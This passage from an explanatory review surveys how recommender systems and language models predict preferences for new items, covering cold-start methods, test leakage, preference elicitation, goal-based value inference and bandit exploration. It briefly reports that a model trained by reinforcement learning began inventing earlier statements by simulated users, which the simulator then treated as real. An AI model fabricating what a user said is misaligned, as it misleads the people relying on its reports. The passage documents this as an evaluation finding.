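Two studies from the second half of 2026 report better results on new items. Loveland, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Item Semantics for Free*, looked at what happens when engineers add semantic IDs to a language model's vocabulary. The usual practice is to give each new code token random starting values, which discards the meaning that went into computing the code. After training, the tokens were organized mainly by popularity. Their analysis of training shows why. After S steps, a code v has the values

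x_v(S) = x_v(0) + η ñ_v Σ h(t) + η Σ Δ_v(t)

where x_v(0) is its starting value, η is the step size, and ñ_v is how many more times than average v was part of the correct answer. h(t) is the model's average internal state at step t when it predicts a code, and Δ_v(t) covers everything specific to v. Because h(t) is the same for every code, the middle term moves common codes in one direction and rare codes in the opposite direction. This can raise the scores of popular codes whoever the person is.

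Their remedy is to start each token at the centre of the group of descriptions that its code stands for. This raised Recall@5 on cold items by an average of 37% across five datasets, and by 60% on MovieLens. The advantage fell to 14% when the model first had one round of training that linked codes to text. But the tests used a looser definition of cold start, counting an item as cold if it had been the correct answer in training at most once, so some cold items did have a reaction on record.

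In *Rethinking Semantic ID Construction for Generative Recommendation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute codes without any training. They use a method called SimHash, which is like drawing a random line across a map of the dishes and recording which side each dish is on. Eight lines give eight yes-or-no answers, which together form one of 256 possible codes. Similar dishes fall on the same side of most lines. The full system, FLASH, gives each item 32 or 64 of these codes and predicts them all at once. It scores every item in the catalogue by adding up the log-probabilities of its codes, so beam search can't eliminate a new item before it is scored. FLASH also keeps its representation of each item close to the original text embedding.

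On new items, FLASH beat both TIGER and SASRec in all four product categories tested. Much of this advantage probably comes from the rest of the system rather than from SimHash. On familiar toys, replacing SimHash with OPQ codes lowered FLASH's Recall@10 only from 0.0914 to 0.0905.

The "new" items here were a random 5% of the test items, removed from training as in the original TIGER experiment. This is strict cold start, but as in other tests that remove items at random, the training data probably included toys very similar to many of the removed ones. Toys that arrive later may belong to a series that didn't exist before, so it is unclear how much of FLASH's advantage would remain on the time-based test.

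### Asking a language model directly

We can also skip the training and describe the options to a general-purpose language model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ItemRAG* with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from the same year. They gave it the titles or descriptions of a shopper's past purchases and asked it to rank ten products, one of which the shopper had bought next. The model put that product first 34.6% to 45.7% of the time, depending on the product category, compared with 10% for guessing.

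LightGCN, a collaborative filtering method trained on other shoppers' purchases, scored between 35.8% and 51.7% on the same task. The language model came close without using anyone else's purchases. However, the nine wrong products were chosen at random, which makes the task much easier than searching a whole catalogue. If someone has bought three fishing reels, it is easy to pick fishing line from a list that also contains a yoga mat and a bicycle pump.

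The researchers then simulated new products by deleting every purchase of the products that were the right answers from their data. For each one, their method found five other products with similar descriptions and added a summary of what people had bought along with those to the prompt. Accuracy rose to between 47.7% and 57.9%, only about 1% lower on average than when the products' own purchase records were available. The model's general knowledge was useful, but other people's purchases involving similar products added a good deal more accuracy.

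### Items the model has already read about

Deleting a product's purchases from a table leaves any text about the product in a language model's training data. GPT-4.1-mini's training data may include reviews of the "new" products, and a review records another person's reaction. If a food critic has written about dish C, the training data may include at least one diner's opinion of it even when its column in the restaurant's table is empty.

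This problem can affect time-based tests too. The toy data in *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* contain 11,924 items, the same number as a standard set of Amazon toys whose reviews end in July 2014. If it is the same set, even the newest toys went on sale years before the language models in the study were trained. Splitting the data by date would keep later purchases out of the recommender's training, but the language models could still have learned from later writing about the toys. Some of the advantage of titles may come from that writing.

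Models can also memorize the test data. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) discusses evidence that models from OpenAI and the LLaMA family have memorized MovieLens-1M, an older set of about a million film ratings. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) points out that larger models memorize more of it. A larger model can therefore score better on this test without being better at predicting tastes.

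One way to check is to test a model on material from after its training cutoff. *Large Language Models as Narrative-Driven Recommenders* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, on requests for film suggestions posted on Reddit between October 2021 and July 2024. The comparison supported the study's earlier results. But the answer to a new request can be an old film, so this mainly tests whether the model had memorized the conversations. A test of new items would need films released after the cutoff, described to the model without any reviews.

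For a shop, it doesn't matter whether a good recommendation comes from reasoning about a description or remembering a review, but the difference matters a great deal for unprecedented outcomes, which nobody has reviewed. However, people write about many things that have never happened to them, such as de Font-Reaulx's scorpion in the bedroom. Novels, political arguments and philosophical thought experiments contain many judgements of imagined outcomes, and a language model can learn from them. These judgements are weaker evidence than reactions to real outcomes, because people can be wrong about how they would feel. There are also no such judgements for outcomes nobody has imagined.

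## Asking for requirements and reasoning from goals

We can also ask people what they want, as knowledge-based recommenders do. *Constraint-Based Recommender Systems*, by Felfernig, Friedrich and colleagues, says this suits products that people rarely buy, such as cars and financial services. Few customers rate them, and what someone chose years ago is a poor guide to what they need now.

### From requirements to a product

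Suppose a researcher wants survey software, and five packages are available. One possible feature is A/B testing, which shows different versions of a question to different people and compares the answers.

| Package | A/B testing | Statistics | Multiple-choice questions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Free |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | 100 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | 100 |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | 100 |
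| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

A constraint-based recommender treats each requirement as a condition that the product must meet. If the researcher asks for A/B testing, packages 3 and 5 remain.

Customers don't always know which technical features they need, so these systems also contain rules that translate needs into features. In an investment example from Felfernig and colleagues, when a customer says they want to invest for the short term, a rule limits the search to products with a minimum investment period of less than three years. Other rules exclude combinations of requirements that make no sense, such as a high-risk investment for a short period. The system can recommend any product that satisfies all the rules, given the customer's answers.

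The system can use a weighted utility to choose between packages 3 and 5. Suppose each feature earns a package 10 points for quality, being free earns it 10 points for economy, and the researcher cares equally about both. Package 5 then scores 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 and package 3 scores 10, so the system recommends package 5.

A case-based recommender replaces the strict conditions with similarity. It measures how well a product meets each requirement and combines the results into one score. How it measures the fit depends on the attribute. A lower price is always better, a car is either the right colour or not, and a television for a small living room should be as close as possible to a particular size. It can always recommend something, even if the best match is poor.

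### When no product fits

Now suppose the researcher wants A/B testing and multiple-choice questions for free. The free package has neither feature, so the researcher can either pay or give up both.

Finding the best compromise among many requirements could take a long time, because n requirements have 2ⁿ possible subsets. Felfernig and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the system checks every product against every requirement once and counts the failures. Package 5 fails only on price, while every other package fails two requirements, so the smallest compromise is to accept package 5's price.

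Counting failures treats all requirements as equally important. If the researcher assigns 5 points to being free and 2 to each feature, giving up both features loses only 4 points, so package 1 is the better compromise.

Critiquing lets people make these compromises as they go. The system shows a product and the customer asks for a change, such as "like this, but cheaper". Suppose the system starts with package 1 and the researcher asks for more ways to analyse the answers. Package 1 already has statistics, so the system looks for a package that also has A/B testing. No free package has it, so the system shows package 3, which otherwise matches. The researcher then asks for multiple-choice questions and accepts package 5.

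Felfernig and colleagues note that novices find this easy to understand. It also helps people who can't list their requirements at the start, because they may notice they want something only when they see a product without it.

### What the rules cost

If a sixth package comes out tomorrow that is free and has every feature the researcher needs, the system can recommend it without any ratings, because it can match the catalogue's description of the package to the researcher's requirements.

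But suppose the new package's main attraction is that it writes the questionnaire itself. The table has no column for this feature, so the system has no question or rule about it. Someone has to realise that the feature matters before an expert can add a rule for it. The expert doesn't have to wait for data, which is an advantage over learning from ratings, but the rule will only be as good as the expert's guess about what people will want.

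Writing the rules takes a lot of work because the people who understand the products usually can't program and have to explain what they know to engineers. Felfernig and colleagues call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The rules also go out of date. For example, the camera resolution that people consider good enough for an A4 print rises as they get used to sharper pictures.

Reasonable rules can also conflict. In another of the investment examples, one rule requires customers who accept high risk to invest for the long term, and another limits long-term investors to expected returns of between 4% and 9%. Together they exclude a customer who accepts high risk in the hope of a return above 9%, although the expert wanted the system to serve that customer. Software can trace the problem to these two rules, but only if the expert has foreseen such a customer and written down the case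 as a test.

Written rules also tend to be less accurate than collaborative filtering when there are enough ratings. On data from a cigar retailer, collaborative filtering was more accurate than a knowledge-based system for customers with ten or more known ratings. In another study that Felfernig and colleagues describe, the best combination used rules to remove unsuitable products and collaborative filtering to rank the rest. Early evidence also suggests that rules learned from past purchases can be more accurate than rules written by experts. Unlike a collaborative ranking, these learned rules could also apply to a new product.

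### What people say they will buy

All these methods assume that people can say what they want. Market researchers have tested a version of this assumption by asking people whether they intend to buy something and later checking whether they did. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) reviews 60 years of this work. A typical survey asks how likely someone is to buy a product within a certain number of months, with five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy".

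People's stated intentions to buy predict their purchases, but imperfectly. Someone who plans to replace their car may put it off after losing their job, and someone with no such plan may need a new car after a crash. Intentions can still be useful for forecasting sales of familiar products. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, found that combining several intentions-based forecasts gave errors about a third lower than extrapolating past sales.

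Intentions seem to be less reliable for newer kinds of product. For *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using*, Alexander (2008) surveyed 2,692 people in 2004 about 28 communication and entertainment products. People who planned to buy a product within six months answered four questions about it, including how certain they were of its benefits and how much they would have to change their behaviour to get them. Each product's newness score was the average of these answers. Flat-screen televisions had the lowest score and blogging services the highest. The score measures how unfamiliar a product would be to use, so streaming television scored much higher than flat screens even though both had come out in the same year.

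About four months later, 620 of these people reported on 1,738 planned purchases. Alexander estimated that 28% to 37% of those who had planned to buy a flat-screen television had done so, compared with 13% to 19% for blogging services. This may be partly because people think mainly about the appeal of a distant purchase, and consider the practical details only when the time comes.

The evidence for this difference is weaker than those figures suggest. When Alexander reanalysed the data with each product as a single observation, newness had a significant effect only after adjusting for price and for how many people already owned the product. But the newness scale ran from 4 to 20 and all 28 averages were between 8.9 and 11.8, so the study compared products that differed only moderately in newness. The gap could be larger for something unprecedented. Someone who doesn't buy a product may also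 still want it but be unable to afford it, so not buying it doesn't prove they were wrong to think they would like it.

Researchers can correct for some of these errors. *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz, 2002) recommends asking people for probabilities instead of a yes or no, and estimating their true intentions from the answers. *Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings* (Infosino, 1986) compared people's ratings from a few weeks before a product's launch with what they later bought. The resulting model used a limited market trial to forecast sales to other groups and at other prices.

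These corrections depend on records of what people did after answering. If 30% of the people who said they would buy earlier products did, we could multiply the next survey's result by 0.3. But Alexander's results suggest that this proportion is lower for more novel products, and we don't know how much lower it would be for an unprecedented option.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

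Older systems asked scripted questions, but a language model can hold a conversation, and researchers have begun training models to do this well. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues started with complete written profiles of people's film tastes. They removed the details one at a time, starting with the most specific, and had a model write a question that would recover each one. They then trained a second model to ask these questions in the opposite order, so that it asks about genres before directors.

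Their method improved how well the model reconstructed the profiles, but the person answering its questions was simulated by another language model that had been given the full profile. If the profile didn't cover a question, the simulated person replied that they didn't know. The test therefore shows whether a model can find preferences that are already written down, while real people may have to work out what they think as they answer.

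Without special training, models have often done badly at this. *PrefDisco* (2025) tested 21 leading models on ten tasks. In 29.0% of cases, the models' tailored answers matched the person's preferences less well than generic answers did. Newer models may do better.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system that learns more from each answer a person gives. CAPE predicts how someone would like a question answered, for example in a casual tone or with formal definitions. It first learns from many complete profiles which preferences go together. It then asks a new person up to five questions and uses the answers to predict their other preferences.

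Suppose half of all people are casual readers and half are formal readers, and that 90% of casual readers and 10% of formal readers like a conversational tone. If someone says they don't want a conversational tone, the probability that they are a formal reader rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If 80% of formal readers and 20% of casual readers like formal definitions, the probability that this person likes them rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, even though nobody has asked them about formal definitions. The system can choose each question by estimating how much the answer will reveal about the person's type.

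The table compares the final answers on four sets of problems. A score of 0 means the answer matched the person's preferences no better than a generic answer did, and 100 means it matched them as well as an answer written with full knowledge of those preferences.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model, five questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
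| Language model trained by reinforcement learning, five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE's five questions add only about five points to its accuracy. It averages 80.8, while assuming that everyone has average preferences scores 75.5 without asking anything, so most of CAPE's accuracy comes from knowing what people in general prefer. Bose and colleagues emphasise the larger gap between CAPE and reinforcement learning, which averages 68.5. The prompted model had no data on people's general preferences and was a small model from 2024, so its low scores don't show how well today's best models would do.

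These users were also simulated, which can cause problems. When Bose and colleagues made the simulated users more talkative, the model trained by reinforcement learning began inventing earlier statements by the user, and the simulator responded as if they were real.

CAPE is a form of collaborative filtering in which questions take the place of items, so a question nobody has answered has an empty column, just as an unrated item does. Bose and colleagues also say that their method doesn't help people form preferences they haven't yet considered.

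### Inferring values from the values they serve

The researcher buying survey software probably wants A/B testing for some further purpose, perhaps to find out which wording gets more honest answers. If a new package did this better without A/B testing, the stated requirement would still rule it out.

De Font-Reaulx proposes to solve the value generalization problem by reasoning from people's aims. The paper's main example is Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. If we know that she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine helps, we can infer that she will value being vaccinated even if she has never mentioned vaccines. We can also reason in the other direction. If we see her get vaccinated, we can infer that she probably wants to avoid flu.

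The paper gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x_i)

Here r(o) is what o is worth to the person for its own sake, and the sum covers the other outcomes x_i that o affects. The impact on a single outcome x is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

The symbol ¬ means "not", and P stands for the person's own probability estimates. As far as x is concerned, the first bracket is the value the person expects if o happens, and the second is the value they expect if it doesn't.

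Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She believes the vaccine cuts her chance of flu from 0.3 to 0.1, and the injection itself is worth −2 to her. The lower chance of flu is worth (−100 × 0.1) − (−100 × 0.3) = 20, so vaccination is worth 20 − 2 = 18. If she were already immune, the vaccine would not change her chance of flu and would be worth −2.

When the absence of x is worth 0, as here, the impact is the value of x times the change in its probability. The formula is then the same kind of weighted sum that a content-based recommender uses. The weights are the person's more basic values, and the attributes are the changes in probability that the new outcome would cause.

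Reasoning from goals lets us predict some preferences without any record of them. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion makes injury more likely and nearly everyone values their health. Similarly, we can predict that people would not want an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would destroy many things they care about. This prediction requires evidence of what people value and what causes harm, but no precedent for the catastrophe itself.

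De Font-Reaulx argues that value learning researchers have neglected this kind of inference because of how they represent values. In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function, which scores how good each state is. If the AI sees Miriam get vaccinated, it may conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It could not then infer that she wants to avoid flu, and might expect her to want the injection even if she were immune. De Font-Reaulx suggests using networks that also represent people's beliefs about which outcomes lead to which others.

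### Getting the arithmetic right

The formula above is simplified, and de Font-Reaulx notes that the probabilities should describe causes, not just correlations. Suppose Miriam believes that hospital workers are more likely than other people both to get vaccinated and to catch flu. Learning that a stranger is vaccinated might then raise her estimate of that person's chance of flu, even if she doesn't think the vaccine causes flu. To work out the vaccine's value, we have to ask what she thinks would happen if we vaccinated someone and changed nothing that came before. The paper uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator, a notation for this kind of intervention.

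The simplified formula also counts some effects twice when one outcome leads to another. Suppose Miriam minds flu only because it would make her miss a week of work, that missing the week has a value of −100 to her, and that nothing else would make her miss it. The formula gives flu a value of −100, but it also gives not having flu a value of +100, because avoiding flu saves the week. The difference between the two is then 200 instead of 100, which raises the value of vaccination from 18 to 38. We can avoid this by tracing each effect to the most basic values and counting it once there.

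### What the inference needs to know

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the method works only if we can accurately predict what an option will cause. Given Miriam's values, the injection is worth having only if it reduces her chance of flu by more than 0.02. We can estimate that reduction for a vaccine that millions of people have had, but we have no such data for an unprecedented outcome. The BART forecasters made mistakes even about how far people would have to walk to a bus stop.

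The method also needs the person's basic values, which are hard to infer from behaviour. Miriam might have been vaccinated only because her employer required it. Her behaviour would look the same as if she wanted to avoid flu, but she would feel differently about a new pill that prevented flu and didn't satisfy her employer. De Font-Reaulx suggests combining behaviour with what we already know about the person. If we know that a shopper hates anchovies, for example, we can guess that he picked up a can of them by mistake. This helps when we have the right background information.

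De Font-Reaulx also cites neuroscience studies that suggest the brain assigns value to options by estimating their consequences. These studies support the idea that people value many things as means to other things. They don't show how many basic values people have, or that we could list them all.

The scorpion and the catastrophe are easy cases because both are bad by almost every basic value. To predict that people would dislike them, we only need to know that people value health and survival. Many choices between unprecedented outcomes would be harder. To predict whether people would prefer a future with less disease or one with more freedom, we need to know how much each matters to them. The formula also adds the effects together, so it would fail for anyone who values a combination differently from the sum of its parts, like the diner who enjoys sugar and chilli only separately.

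The most serious gap is r(o), the value an outcome has for its own sake, which we can't calculate from other values. If a technology gave people a kind of experience that nobody had ever had, we could work out its effects on their health, work and friendships, but not whether they would value the experience itself. Leaving r(o) out of the sum is the same as setting it to 0, as the content-based recommender did with bitterness before anyone had tasted a bitter dish.

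De Font-Reaulx doesn't discuss new basic values, but the paper suggests a possible reply. It describes a basic human capacity to judge experiences as good or bad, from which people's other values develop. If that capacity stays the same, people who have a new experience are applying it to something new more than they are gaining a new value. But we would still have to predict how they would judge an experience unlike any before, and de Font-Reaulx doubts that the capacity simply measures pleasure and pain.

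### Wanting something because of a false belief

The formula uses the person's own beliefs, which may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they think it has a negligible effect on their health. Suppose the enjoyment is worth 10 to them and the true effect on their health is worth −50. The formula then values smoking at 10 using their own beliefs, but at −40 using accurate ones. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help this person smoke and leaves the question open, saying that engineers and philosophers will have to work on it together.

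Designers of recommenders already face a version of this choice. In Felfernig and colleagues' investment example, one rule prevents beginners from choosing high risk, even if they ask for it. The designers have decided that a beginner's request for high risk probably rests on a misunderstanding. The rule may protect many customers, but it also overrules beginners who understand the risk and want to take it.

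An AI that relies on people's actual beliefs respects their choices but can give them things they would regret. Correcting those beliefs first avoids some of that regret, but it lets the AI, or whoever built it, decide which beliefs need correcting, so an AI that is wrong about the facts could override people who are right.

For an unprecedented outcome, the first option may hardly be available, because most people have no beliefs about what the outcome would lead to. The AI would have to supply those beliefs. It could explain the effects it expects and ask people what they think, which would at least let them disagree, but their answers would depend on how accurate and complete the explanation was.

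## Testing the prediction and collecting first reactions

Recommender engineers test predictions about new options in two ways. They take an option that people have already judged, hide the reactions and try to predict them. They also offer the new option to a few people and see how they react. The first method takes little effort but is easy to get wrong, and the second makes sense only when a bad result does little harm.

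### How the future leaks into a test

The usual test of a recommender hides the last item each person chose, trains the system on everything else, and checks whether it recommends the hidden item. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 that tested recommenders on past data, and found that 77.3% used some version of this test. The test keeps each person's choices in order, but people make their last choices at different times, so one person's hidden choice can be years older than another person's training data.

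Suppose Ana last ate at the restaurant in March, Ben came all year, and Cai came only in the summer, when the menu had changed. The test hides Ana's last meal and trains the system on all the others, including Cai's. Ben has eaten some of the same dishes as each of them, so the system may infer that Ana and Cai have similar tastes. It could then recommend a dish for Ana's March meal that the kitchen didn't cook until June. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) describe a similar case in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* and show that it happens in practice. They tested four widely used models on four datasets, and all four models recommended items that were not yet available when the person made the hidden choice.

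This leak is especially damaging for a test of item cold start. Suppose Ana's hidden meal was dish D, on the first day it was served. Nobody had rated it by then, but the training data include the reactions of everyone who ordered it later, so its column isn't empty. *SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026) reports leakage for 89% of the hidden choices in a shopping dataset called Diginetica. Ji and colleagues found that adding future data could raise or lower accuracy and also changed which model came first, so we can't correct for the leak by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

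A split by calendar date, like the one in *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation*, is stricter because items that first appeared after the cutoff have no ratings in the training data.

Gusak and colleagues measured how much the choice of test matters by training 320 versions of three models on each of eight datasets. Their reference test split the data by date and had the models predict each later choice in turn. The usual test, which hides everyone's last item, reversed the reference order of about one pair of versions in seven, estimated from an average rank correlation of 0.71. Splitting by date but predicting only each person's last choice reversed about one pair in twelve. When they compared only the best version of each model, the usual test gave rankings close to the reference, so the leak may distort comparisons less when models are well tuned and most items are familiar.

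But a cutoff date alone doesn't guarantee a good test. When the researchers kept the date split but asked for predictions of all of a person's later choices at once, the correlation with the reference fell to 0.43.

### Testing on items that did not exist yet

Peng and colleagues split each of seven datasets by date into five periods. They trained the models on the first one, two or three periods, tuned them on the next, and tested them on the one after that. They compared TIGER, which generates an item's semantic ID code by code, with SASRec, which identifies items by number and scores each one. The table gives Recall@20, averaged over the three test periods.

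| Dataset | Share of test items that were new | TIGER, familiar / new | SASRec, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 95% | 0.0026 / 0.0000 | 0.0117 / 0.0007 |
| Sports | 95% | 0.0085 / 0.0000 | 0.0694 / 0.0002 |
| Toys | 91% | 0.0137 / 0.0000 | 0.0559 / 0.0000 |
| Sephora | 77% | 0.3375 / 0.0000 | 0.0874 / 0.0253 |
| WikiLife | 57% | 0.3387 / 0.0004 | 0.0668 / 0.0109 |
| WeiboTech | 39% | 0.0681 / 0.0000 | 0.0916 / 0.0000 |
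| WeiboDaily | 25% | 0.4021 / 0.0009 | 0.4528 / 0.0000 |

Both models failed almost completely on new items in most of the datasets. The first three rows, from Amazon reviews, are weaker evidence than they look because the earliest periods contain very little data. For the first Sports test, the models trained on three people's histories. But the last Sports test used 904 histories, and TIGER's recall on new items was still only 0.0001.

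The datasets also measure different things. In the two Weibo datasets, the "items" are other users of a Chinese social network, and the task is to predict whose posts someone will comment on or repost. In WikiLife, the items are places, and the task is to predict where the subject of a Wikipedia biography went next, which often depends on much more than taste.

The researchers then asked which new items TIGER could recommend at all. If even one of an item's codes was missing from the training data, TIGER never recommended that item correctly, which makes sense because training had never rewarded the model for producing that code. On WeiboDaily, recall was only 0.0009 even though every new item consisted entirely of familiar codes. It rose to 0.0014 for items whose first two codes had already occurred together, and to 0.0139 for items whose first three had. That last group made up only 1%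 of the new items and was the most like what the model had already seen. Sports shows the same pattern but adds little evidence, since TIGER's recall in the last test there amounts to about four successes among nearly 36,000 new items.

To find out where TIGER went wrong, Peng and colleagues used a technique they call oracle-prefix probing, in which they supplied the correct first code, or the first two, and let the model generate the rest. For familiar items on WeiboDaily, the share of complete IDs it got right rose from 12% with no help to 47% with one code and 75% with two. For new items, it rose from almost nothing to 0.05% and then 1.5%. Without help, TIGER often predicted the first code of a new item correctly, 30% of the time on Sephora. It could often predict roughly what kind of item a person would choose next, but even with the correct first code, it almost never identified the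 particular new item.

Each of three modified models uses a different possible remedy. TIGER-SID uses the independent OPQ codes described earlier. TIGER-Scorer scores every candidate using its codes and description instead of generating an ID. TIGER-Edge also uses text about past interactions, such as comments. The table gives the share of test histories for which at least one of the top 20 recommendations was right.

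| Model | Sports, new items | WeiboTech, new items | WeiboTech, familiar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 0.02% | 0% | 41.0% |
| TIGER-SID | 0.11% | 1.2% | 49.2% |
| TIGER-Scorer | 1.4% | 2.9% | 16.5% |
| TIGER-Edge | 0.08% | 1.7% | 47.2% |

Scoring the candidates helped most with these new items, which suggests that the need to spell out an exact name was part of the problem, as Yang and colleagues also found. But TIGER-Scorer uses the item's description as well as its codes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring. It also did much worse on familiar items. TIGER-Edge also changes two things at once, because it uses a different kind of decoder. No version got above 3% on new items in any of the seven datasets.

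### A checklist for tests on past data

These results suggest five things to look for in a test of predictions about new options.

1. The test should split the data by date and state how long the test period lasts. On the Diginetica data, the share of choices that involved new items rose from nearly 20% to 40% over the test period, so a longer test would have been a harder one.

2. It should include trivial baselines, such as guessing at random or Schein and colleagues' rule of recommending to the most active people first. SASRec's 0.0253 on new Sephora products looks like a partial success. But SASRec knows a new product only by a number it has never trained on, so this score may be no better than luck in a small catalogue.

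3. It should give separate scores for different degrees of newness. On WeiboDaily, TIGER's combined recall would be about 0.30, which hides a score of almost zero on the quarter of the items that were new. Within the new items, we would also want to separate new combinations from values outside the observed range and attributes that have never varied.

4. It should check calibration, which means checking that things predicted to happen 10% of the time do happen about 10% of the time. This too needs separate figures for new items. Suppose a system predicts that people will like 11% of 900 old items and 1% of 100 new ones, and they actually like 10% of each. It predicts 100 likes in total and there are 100, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but its prediction for new items is ten times too low.

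5. It should let the system abstain, and report both how often it answers and how accurate it is when it does. If a good recommendation is worth 1 point and a bad one costs 4, the system should recommend an item only when the chance of success is above 80%. A test that counts every abstention as a mistake rewards guessing.

Even a test that does all this relies on logs, which record reactions only to items that people came across. The old recommender largely determined which items those were. If it rarely showed new items, few people chose them, and a system will score worse for recommending new items that people would have liked. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this became a loop at Pinterest, a site where people collect images. When a model underrates new images, the system shows fewer of them, which leaves less data to correct the model, and the loop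 continues until someone shows people the new images.

### Deciding how often to try something new

Each new item a system shows takes the place of one that people are known to like. Mathematicians call this tradeoff a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between learning which is best and playing the one that looks best so far.

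One solution, the upper confidence bound, ranks items by an optimistic estimate. It adds a bonus to each item's estimated success rate, and the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. Pinterest uses these two formulas at different stages of its system:

estimate = (r₀N + e) / (N + n)

bonus = α / √(1 + βn)

Here n is the number of times the system has shown the item and e is the number of positive reactions. The starting guess r₀ counts as much as N showings, and α and β set the size of the bonus and how quickly it shrinks.

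We can add the estimate and the bonus to decide whether to serve dish D. Suppose 50 of 100 diners liked dish A, and nobody has tried dish D. Let r₀ be 0.5, N be 4, α be 0.3 and β be 1. Dish A's estimate is 0.50 and its bonus is 0.03, so its total is 0.53.

| Reactions to dish D so far | Estimate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| One dislike | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
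| One like, one dislike | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Two dislikes | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

The restaurant serves dish D first because so little is known about it. It keeps serving D after one dislike but goes back to dish A after two in a row. This can be a mistake, because even if 70% of all diners would like dish D, there is a 9% chance that the first two won't. A larger bonus would protect good dishes from bad luck, but the restaurant would also serve more bad ones.

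The earlier methods can supply the starting guess, r₀. Pinterest trains a model to predict it from an item's content and information about the item on other sites. A prediction from attributes doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, because real reactions gradually replace it.

Thompson sampling, the other common solution, uses chance instead of a bonus. The system keeps a distribution of plausible success rates for each item, draws a random number from each distribution, and shows the item with the highest draw. An item whose success rate is uncertain has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw.

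*Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the starting distribution matters. A common choice treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the best existing item succeeds 5% of the time, a new item then beats it in about 95% of draws. Large systems often update only every few hours, so a bad item can take most of the traffic until the next update. The paper's method sets the starting distribution so that a new item wins a chosen share of draws, such as 3%.

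In a 20-day test on thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise games, this method cut wasted showings by 21% and raised the main measure of success by up to 0.20%. The starting distribution may not explain all of the improvement, because the old system also discarded everything it had learned about the existing thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, while the new system kept it.

### Choosing whom to ask first

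A system can also learn more from each trial by choosing the right people. *ExcUseMe* (Aharon, Anava and colleagues, 2015) studies how to do this in collaborative filtering.

Their method starts with someone who reacts to a lot of items. If that person ignores the new item, it tries someone with different tastes. Once somebody reacts, it looks for similar people. After each trial it recalculates the item's latent factors and gives every person u the score

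V_u · V + b_u

where V_u is the person's factors, V is the current estimate of the item's factors, and b_u measures how readily the person reacts to things in general. People arrive one at a time, so the system can't simply pick the highest score. It watches some arrivals to set a standard, then picks the next person who meets it.

The researchers treated 200 items as new in each of three datasets of film and song ratings. In every scenario, their method had lower prediction error than the alternatives, including one that picks the people whose answers should in theory be most informative. Most people ignore most items, so finding someone who reacts at all is useful. However, the test counted any rating as a positive reaction, even one star, so it shows how to find people who will take an interest in an item but may not like it.

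This method also conflicts somewhat with the earlier calculation of dish D's attributes, which needed two diners with different tastes. If we ask only people who resemble the first enthusiast, we learn that they like the dish, but we learn less about why.

### What live experiments found

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, tested a way of choosing audiences for new videos on a large short-video service run by Google. Their system keeps an estimate of how often each new video satisfies viewers. It doesn't show the video to anyone whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below that estimate. Suppose a video has satisfied 4 of its first 10 viewers. With a uniform starting distribution, the estimate is 0.42 and the cutoff is 0.14, so the system would still show the video to someone with a predicted satisfaction of 0.25.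 Once the video has satisfied 40 of 100 viewers, the cutoff is 0.31, and the system would no longer show it to that person.

This rule reduced the number of exploratory showings by 20%, and the number of videos the main system could recommend grew by 10%. Viewers were also more satisfied with the new videos they saw. The system learned more from fewer showings because fewer went to people who were unlikely to enjoy the video. Its predictions were well calibrated except where satisfaction was very low.

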